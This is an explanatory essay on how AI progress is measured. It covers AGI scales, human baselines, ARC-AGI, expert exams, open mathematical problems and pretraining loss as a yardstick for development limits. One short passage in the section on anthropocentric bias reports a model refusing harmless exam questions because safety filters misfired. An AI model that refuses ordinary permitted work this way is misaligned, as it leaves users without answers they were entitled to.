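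They also warn that a sum can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and would then have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores combine, with an exponent p that determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If M is the combined score and x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of their maximum, a generalised mean of this kind is:

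M = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, 57% for GPT-5. With p = 0.5, it falls to 49%. As p approaches zero, it approaches the geometric mean, which is 0% because GPT-5 scored 0% on memory storage. Lower exponents make it harder to reach a high total by improving only what a model already does well, but choosing the exponent is also a judgement.

A theory about differences between people may not apply to machines. Someone who knows a lot of history can usually also remember yesterday's conversation, so a test of one ability is some evidence of the other. But GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 on knowledge and 0 on storing new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore separates the well-tested psychological theory from Hendrycks and colleagues' choices in adapting and weighting the tests, which need their own justification.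 It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts.

Developers can also compensate for a weak ability with a strong one. For example, a model that can't store memories may reread a long record of earlier conversations every time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and think it takes too much computation for work that builds on weeks of experience. A customer, however, may care only whether the assistant remembers the project. If a version that needed less computation did that reliably, a score of zero for memory would be hard to justify.

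### The share of the world's people who would succeed

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population as their reference group. They assign a level to each test item instead of giving a system a percentile. If a share p of the world's people would answer an item correctly, its level is:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With B = 10, an item that 1% of people solve is at level 2, because 0.01 is 10 to the power of −2.

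| Share who would succeed | Level (B = 10) | People, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 8 billion |
| 10% | 1 | 800 million |
| 1% | 2 | 80 million |
| 0.001% | 5 | 80,000 |
| One person | 9.9 | 1 |
| Nobody | Undefined | 0 |

Romero and colleagues build on ADeLe, an earlier framework that describes what an item requires on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and attention. A language model reads the item and follows written rules to rate each demand from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a word problem may require a lot of quantitative reasoning but little attention. ADeLe's own formula adds half a level, which puts the 1% item at 2.5.

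Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to extrapolate from the results of people who took them. In one item from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The researchers give the model the question, a description of the students and their success rate. They then ask what share of people worldwide would succeed in 2025, allowing for differences in age, schooling and health, and for what people forget after leaving school. An estimate of 5% moves the item from level 0.7 to level 1.3.

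To check the method, the researchers gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to predict the results of the full sample. For two of the tests, they also calculated the error from using the subgroup's success rate as the prediction.

| Test | Average error with a language model | Average error with the subgroup's rate |
|---|---|---|
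| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 3.0–4.3 percentage points | 6.8 points |
| PISA (15-year-olds) | 8.7–11.2 points | Not reported |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five did worse than the unchanged rates, and the other two were only slightly better. The unchanged rates also ordered the items more accurately, correlating at 0.83 with the true results, compared with 0.53–0.71 for the models. The extrapolations worked moderately well for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia (a correlation of about 0.59), but hardly at all for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt (about 0.02).

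This check is easier than extrapolating to the whole world, because each subgroup was already part of the sample whose results the models had to predict. When the researchers asked the models for worldwide success rates on TIMSS items, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' results by an average of 9 percentage points, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. The models' estimates conflict, and no worldwide results exist to show which is closest.

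Even small errors are serious for difficult items. If the true share is 50% and the estimate is 53%, the level changes by less than 0.03. If the true share is 1% and the estimate is 4%, the level falls from 2 to 1.4. An average error of 3 percentage points therefore does not show that estimates are accurate at level 4, the part of the scale that matters most for advanced AI, where one person in 10,000 succeeds.

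The researchers also found that different abilities need different bases. They estimated a base of about 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), 5.1 for knowledge and 1.26 for spatial reasoning. By the formula, one person in about 33,000 succeeds at level 3 for volume, compared with one in 130 for knowledge and one in two for spatial reasoning. A chart using the original levels could therefore make a model's spatial reasoning look exceptional when it is ordinary. Correcting the bases should make the scales comparable, but the corrections rely on the same extrapolations. For reasoning about other people's minds, the estimates even implied that higher-rated items were easier, probably because there were too few difficult ones.

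### A system above and below people

An AI system could solve mathematical problems that no person can, remember recent events worse than almost any adult, and read radar signals directly.

| Scale | Mathematics | Memory | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman | Below Competent; may or may not lower the overall level | Superhuman by definition |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 10%, the most it can score | 0% for storage, so the total can't exceed 90% | Not included |
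| Population levels | No defined level, since nobody succeeds | A low level, if a suitable scale exists | No defined level |

Morris and colleagues reason that a system with an ability no human has outperforms all humans at it. This lets Levels of AGI cover such abilities, but its Superhuman label is nearly useless for them. A program that translates whale calls would be Superhuman whether it got a tenth of them right or all of them. A parking sensor that measures distance by ultrasound would also be Superhuman. Burnell and colleagues leave abilities that humans lack to later versions of their taxonomy, noting that AI systems can already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

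When a system's abilities are uneven, a profile is more useful than a total score. A safety inspector needs to know that a system is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, even if its poor memory gives it a low overall score. Romero and colleagues report a separate level for each ability, and Burnell and colleagues report a separate percentile for each faculty. Levels of AGI can also rate abilities separately, and it recommends that developers publish the mixture of levels for each model.

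Systems that outperform everyone can be ranked by how far they exceed people. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) divides a system's average lead over a group of experts by the uncertainty in that lead, and calls the system superhuman on a family of tasks if the result reaches a threshold such as 2. The result has no upper limit, but it grows with the number of tasks, so it shows how sure the testers are that a system is ahead rather than how far ahead it is. Suppose the average lead is 2 points and varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10. With 25 tasks, the uncertainty is 10/√25 = 2 points and the result is 1. With 400 tasks, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 points and the same system gets a result of 4.

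### Choosing and testing the people

These scales compare AI with very different groups of people. Levels of AGI uses adults with the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, but explain that a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, which few graduates have. Romero and colleagues include babies and people with dementia, and acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier to reach.

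Suppose a system writes English essays better than 60% of the people who can write them. It is Competent on Google DeepMind's original scale. If 1.5 billion people can write such an essay, 600 million of them, or 7.5% of the world's population, write better ones than the system. An essay of that quality is at about level 1.1 on the population scale with B = 10. The 7.5% figure would change if more people learned English, even if the system and the fluent writers stayed the same.

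Many human baselines don't represent any well-defined group. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 of them in *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (2025) and proposed a checklist for reporting them. According to a summary of the findings by Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, researchers often tested a small number of people who were easy to recruit. Some gave people and models different sets of questions, and some didn't report the uncertainty in the human scores.

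Each of these practices can produce a false claim that AI has passed human level. If 20 people average 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63 to 77, so a model that scores 75 may not be better than the average of the population they were drawn from. If the 20 are crowd workers who earn more by finishing quickly, the average for people who are trying may be well above 77. And if the people answered only 50 of the model's 500 questions, some of the difference in scores may come from which 50 they got.

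Better sampling costs more but is feasible for ordinary adults. It is much harder for rare skills, because a claim about the 99th percentile of virologists requires testing hundreds of virologists. Test conditions also matter, so Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system. However, if both are allowed to search the internet, a memory test measures how well they search instead.

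### The objection to replacement as a yardstick

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing AI against people at all, however well researchers sample the people. It argues that developers improve what benchmarks reward, so tests of AI alone against people alone encourage products that replace workers. Tests of people working with AI would instead reward systems that ask useful questions, admit uncertainty and help their users learn.

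They cite evidence that the two kinds of test can favour different systems. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that the most accurate AI wasn't always the best teammate, because people have trouble predicting when a complex model will be wrong. How people use a model also matters. In a 2024 study by Chen and Chan, feedback from a language model helped non-experts produce work closer to expert quality, while experts did worse when the model wrote the main content for them.

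Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with software. Programmers would fix real bugs from open-source projects alone, with AI in real time, or by exchanging work with AI in turns. In a fourth condition, AI would work alone. The researchers would measure how many bugs were fixed in each condition, how often people rightly rejected the AI's suggestions, and whether the programmers' unaided skill improved. They would keep tests of AI alone for screening and for products such as self-driving cars. They also point out that tests of whether AI helps people make weapons already measure a person and a model together.

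The argument that benchmarks influence research is convincing, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly. Employers who want to save on wages would pay for AI that replaces workers even if every benchmark tested human-AI teams. Team tests also need a human baseline. If people score 40 alone, AI scores 90 alone and the two together score 88, teamwork more than doubles the human score but falls slightly short of the AI's. As models improve, this may happen on more tasks, and the team score will then add little information beyond the AI's own score.

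Romero and colleagues defend the human reference by arguing that policymakers and the public have a sense of what people can do, and need to know which human tasks AI could take over. They also argue that many good units had arbitrary origins. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt used horsepower to help people understand how powerful engines were. Someone can measure an engine in horsepower without wanting to replace horses, so this defence is compatible with much of what Kulveit and colleagues want.

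But engineers can measure a ship's engine at 100,000 horsepower because they can measure power without horses. The formula for population levels provides no such independent way to measure an item's difficulty once nobody can solve it. ADeLe's written rules could in principle describe harder demands at level 12 or 15, but the levels would then depend on the rules, and the human unit would be only a label.

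### A measure without people

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an author of both Levels of AGI and its follow-up, had earlier proposed a measure that doesn't refer to people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

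Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. An environment could be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program about one billionth.

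This measure can rank two systems that both outperform every human, and it includes abilities with no human counterpart. It needs no human baseline, so changes in how people work can't make it outdated. However, nobody can calculate it exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for a very long time without showing whether they will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

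The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Suppose there are only three environments. On machine 1, their shortest programs have 2, 3 and 5 bits. On machine 2, which has built-in instructions that make the third environment easy to describe, the lengths are 5, 3 and 2.

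| | Reward in the three environments | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9, 0.4, 0 | 0.275 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 0.231 | 0.341 |

Agent A is more intelligent when measured with the first machine, and agent B is when measured with the second. The program lengths for any two reference machines can differ only by a limited amount, but a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure entirely subjective.

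Researchers can approximate the universal intelligence measure by testing agents on a random sample of short programs, as Shane Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 with a very small programming language. This gives a usable score for simple learning agents, but the score depends on the language chosen. It also gives almost no weight to anything as complicated as a hospital or a company's network, because the shortest program that simulates one would be extremely long. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can break into such a network would still have to test it on that task.

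## Tests chosen for being easy or hard for people

Designers often choose test questions by how hard people find them, so human ability can influence a test even when nobody compares the results with a human score. Some designers look for questions that people answer easily and AI models get wrong, while others look for questions that only a few specialists can answer. Models do badly on both kinds of test at first, but the low scores haven't lasted long.

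### ARC-AGI's puzzles and games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that people acquire very early in life, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle is unique, so memorised solutions don't help. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a system can do well on many other tests just by knowing a lot.

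The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since released two harder versions. All the versions are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues put it in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
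| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules combined | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 91% (winner of the 2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026) |

ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT models' scores rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024. Then o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

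ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's contest winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's. Contestants have to work without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four small graphics chips. Its agents use an open-source language model to write and test programs that transform the grids.

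The foundation suspects that some earlier progress came from training on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like ARC-AGI's, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a supposedly new puzzle may be quite similar to ones the model has trained on.

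### What "easy for people" means

Early human scores on ARC-AGI-1 varied widely. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles. In an outside study, people averaged 83.8% on 40 public puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) then collected 15,744 attempts at all 800 public puzzles, and people averaged 76% on the easier half and 64% on the harder half. So whether o3's score of 75.7% reached human level depends on which people and puzzles are used for comparison.

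The foundation tested people more systematically for ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Over several months, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Players see a grid of coloured cells and have a few possible actions, but they get no instructions and have to discover the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept games that at least two of them completed.

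That is a lenient standard for "easy". If only 30% of people could complete a game, there would still be an 85% chance that at least two out of ten would do so. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group, but a typical person might well fail many of them.

The score for each level compares the number of actions that the AI takes with a human baseline:

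S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h*, the human baseline, is roughly the median among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that completes only the first level, in twice as many actions as the baseline, scores 1.7% for the game. Models that scored below 1% in March 2026 may therefore still have completed some levels.

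### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

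In the second set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to complete the games. People still cost less, however. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

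The test can't show how far models will surpass the human baseline, because its formula gives almost no credit for doing so. A test designed this way saturates soon after AI reaches human level. The foundation had said in advance that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It is now considering how to test self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people can't easily do either, so a test of them would probably have to drop the principle behind the first three versions.

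### Humanity's First Exam

The best models can still get simpler questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no specialist knowledge. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

The researchers, all from Google, wrote questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each question without a calculator or search engine, and the researchers kept the questions that at least three people answered correctly. After an audit for ambiguity and wrong answers, 136 questions remained. Each has three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

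They also measured consistency. A model passes a family of four related questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, which makes sixteen correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on one try | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (one of the five models used to choose questions) | 84.5% | 51.7% |

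The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try and averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly on all sixteen tries. If each try had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The models did better than this because each one's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly.

This matters for automated work, where one mistake in sixteen steps may ruin the result. But the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent. People answered 90.8% of the original 136 questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get sixteen answers in a row right about 21% of the time. Human mistakes may cluster, though, and nobody gave the people repeated trials or the variants, so their consistency is unknown.

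Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models often misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, especially when one object partly hid another. More reasoning helped little with vision. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

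Across 19 types of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects, one of the easiest tasks for people, was among the models' weakest. The exact correlation isn't very meaningful, because the figures come from slightly different sets of questions, all written to make models fail. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model can do what people find easy just because it can do something they find hard.

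### How the choice of questions creates a gap

Suppose there are 10,000 everyday questions, and people answer 95% of any sample correctly. A model always fails the same 200 and gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 98%, higher than the human average. If researchers build a test from those 200 questions, people score 95% and the model scores zero.

A newer model answers 180 of the 200 correctly, scoring 90% on the test, but fails 100 other questions that the old model got right. The test includes none of those 100. Across all 10,000 questions, accuracy has risen only from 98% to 98.8%, so the test exaggerates both the original gap and how quickly it closed.

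*Humanity's First Exam* is less extreme because a question qualified if just one of five models failed it once. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions between May and July 2026, before 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out. They acknowledge that they were searching for blind spots, not sampling everyday use. The results can help developers find weaknesses they should fix, but a score of 97.8% doesn't mean that a model fails 2.2% of simple questions in general.

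If AGI means that nobody can find a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, the definition builds in the AI effect, because critics can always keep looking for another such task. People would also fail an equivalent test, made up of questions that are easy for computers and that most people get wrong. It could include multiplying six-digit numbers in one's head. Failing it wouldn't show that people lack general intelligence.

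### Exams at the limit of expertise

Designers of the hardest exams also choose questions that models fail, but they ask specialists to write them. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on the full set (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). By June 2026 the best models had passed 40% (Jedlička, *Quo Vadis?*, 2026). That November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

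Jedlička described the 40% scores as still below the level of human experts. That is true if each expert answers questions in their own specialty, which means comparing one system with the combined knowledge of many people. Almost anyone who took the whole exam alone would probably do much worse than current models, because no one is an expert in all the subjects.

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became outdated even faster. When Epoch AI launched its top tier of research-level problems, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Marro and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% by December 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after launching it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics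 has fallen!* (2026).

The official answers to hard questions are also more likely to be wrong. The research group FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were wrong. Choosing questions that models fail makes this problem worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. It will be marked wrong on 190 good questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. If the designers keep only the questions it was marked wrong on, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

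Careful checking can remove many of these, but it takes a lot of work even for simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the audit removed 115 of 251 families, although at least three out of four people had agreed with the answer to each family's original question. Only a handful of people may be able to check questions at the limit of human knowledge.

Experts who can write hard test questions are expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume in their model that the cost of writing a useful question rises faster and faster as AI improves, because fewer experts can write one hard enough. They also show that a private company will invest too little in good tests if it gets only part of the benefit. A regulator that relies on an exam might therefore have to pay for new questions itself.

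### When people can't set or check the question

Marro and colleagues, writing in February 2026, consider what happens when experts can no longer write hard enough questions or verify the answers. Their method relies on the fact that checking one alleged mistake can be easier than checking a whole solution. A mathematician who cannot confirm a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether a particular counterexample refutes a step on page 12.

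Eight models each wrote one question and answer in each of 44 branches of mathematics, which gave 352 questions. The other models looked for errors in each question and its answer, and a question stayed in the test only if both held up. The seven other models then tried to answer each remaining question, and the model that wrote the question tried to find a specific error in each of their answers. If the model that wrote the question and the model that answered it disagreed, they could debate for up to five turns each. Other models judged the dispute, and people decided when the judges weren't unanimous. This took about 90 hours of human work.

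An answer counts as correct if nobody proves it wrong. The researchers then estimated each model's ability from the results with this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β − α − δ)))

P is the probability that an answer survives, β is the answering model's strength, α is the question writer's skill at writing hard questions, and δ is how much harder or easier this question is than the writer's others. If β is 2 and α and δ are both 0.5, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. The method doesn't require a human score, an official answer, or anyone to rate the questions' difficulty.

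The resulting ranking correlated strongly with three mathematics competitions (0.82 to 0.85). Estimates from some of the questions also predicted 92% of outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for a simple guess based on the average. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model, replaced the human judges. This is encouraging because people may one day be similarly weak compared with the models they judge.

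The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, however, and almost any reasonable test would put models that different in roughly the right order. The four strongest clustered at the top, where a good ranking is harder to produce and more useful. An answer can also survive because every critic misses the same error. Strong models rarely gave contradictory answers that both survived, which could mean that they were right or that they made the same mistakes. The method works only in fields where people can check an error separately, so it suits mathematics and programming better than political advice.

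Proof checkers provide much stronger evidence in mathematics. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. The checker needs no human score, and it works just as well if no person understands the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

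People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The checker will accept a trivial proof of the wrong statement. Marro and colleagues make the same general point about formal verification, and add that it can't cover tasks without a precise specification. A proof checker also doesn't measure how hard the problem was.

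### Open problems as a measure

Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve open problems, which is evidence that the problems are hard. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had solutions from the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

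This is strong evidence of progress that an exam couldn't show once models reach its top score. The result is also hard to inflate, because developers can't train on a solution that doesn't exist. But each problem is a good test only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training. At the same rate of solution, the remaining 68 problems would last about thirteen months. The supply will probably last longer, because the remaining problems may be harder and mathematicians will pose new ones.

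The count is a better measure of the field than of any one model. It depends on how many problems people gave to AI systems and how much computation they used, and failed attempts usually go unreported. The number of papers that mention a problem also measures mathematicians' interest in it, which isn't the same as its difficulty. A regulator could reasonably treat a sudden rise in solved problems as a warning, but couldn't use it to decide whether a particular model needs safeguards.

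The standard is still defined relative to people, because a problem counts as open only if people haven't solved it. Some problems may have stayed open because they were tedious or few people worked on them. An AI system that solves one of these hasn't necessarily done something people couldn't do.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways researchers can judge AI unfairly by human standards. One is to treat a failure as a lack of ability when something incidental caused it. The other is to dismiss a success because the system used a method people don't use.

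ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example of how failure can be misread. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributed much of the problem to the test set-up, which didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning or condense long conversations. With settings for both turned on, the model's score roughly tripled to 38.3%. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. People at the test centre could remember their earlier reasoning, so the original set-up was harder for the model than for them.

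But some kinds of help supply the missing ability. Researchers at Duke University built software around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. On a variant of another game, its score rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different one it stayed at 0%. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and choose legal moves, and that part of what it lacked was a strategy, which the researchers helped to provide. According to The Decoder, Chollet distinguishes the two kinds of help by counting a setting as fair if it wasn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use it. This rule is sensible, but it still leaves GPT-6 Astra with two very different scores, and a law with a threshold of 80% would have to specify which one counts.

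In a smaller example from *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, apparently because harmless questions triggered safety filters. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Refusals inconvenience users, but they are poor evidence that the model can't answer.

Errors of perception are harder to classify. They are incidental to a test of whether a model can count, and the researchers could avoid them by describing the mugs in words. But seeing is part of the ability a model needs to read charts or guide a robot. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since they answer correctly in at least one of sixteen attempts in nearly every family. This is weak evidence, because someone guessing among four answers would also succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 99%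 of the time. Allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each question instead of one raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so its remaining failures look more like things it can't yet do than occasional slips.

Dismissing a success because of its method resembles the AI effect. Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games by inventing a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, which most players wouldn't do. The foundation was right to count its wins anyway, because the games were new to the model and it learned them in fewer moves than people did. The 2020 winner on ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, scored about 20% by searching through huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The good reason to discount that result is that the program's designers had written the operations for these puzzles, so it was little evidence that the program could learn anything else. The same doubt would apply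 to a person who had memorised the operations.

A similar test comes from mathematics, where some critics suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer might do by trying many candidates. djbinder checked this for the 300 most-discussed problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Even a much higher share would not have made the results less valid, since a counterexample refutes a conjecture however it was found. But the method matters for predicting what else the system can do, because a search that works for small networks may be useless when there are too many candidates to try.

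## Limits based on training loss and capability indices

AI companies also track progress with pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Measuring it requires no exam or human score. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that loss misses too much to be used alone. He wanted to combine it with other measures, such as a capability index fitted from many benchmarks.

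### How to compute pretraining loss

At each point in a text, a pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 90%, 50%, 10% and 80%, their losses are 0.11, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the average is 0.83. The token given 10% accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

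Researchers often express the same result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.83 is a perplexity of 2.3, so the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

The test text has to be kept out of training, because a model could otherwise do well from memory. OpenAI has used code from its private codebase as test text since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

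Loss tracks general ability because many different skills help with prediction. A model can more easily predict the next line of a program if it can work out what the program does, and the end of a calculation if it can do the sum. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as compression. A compressor that predicts a file well can store it in fewer bits, since it needs to record only what it failed to predict. In Pachocki's view, most other methods in AI make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

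OpenAI had tracked these figures privately since at least 2019. The table lists the values reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the perplexities they imply, assuming natural logarithms.

| Loss | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
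| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but about five months at the new one.

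The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the whole change.

### Pachocki's common limits

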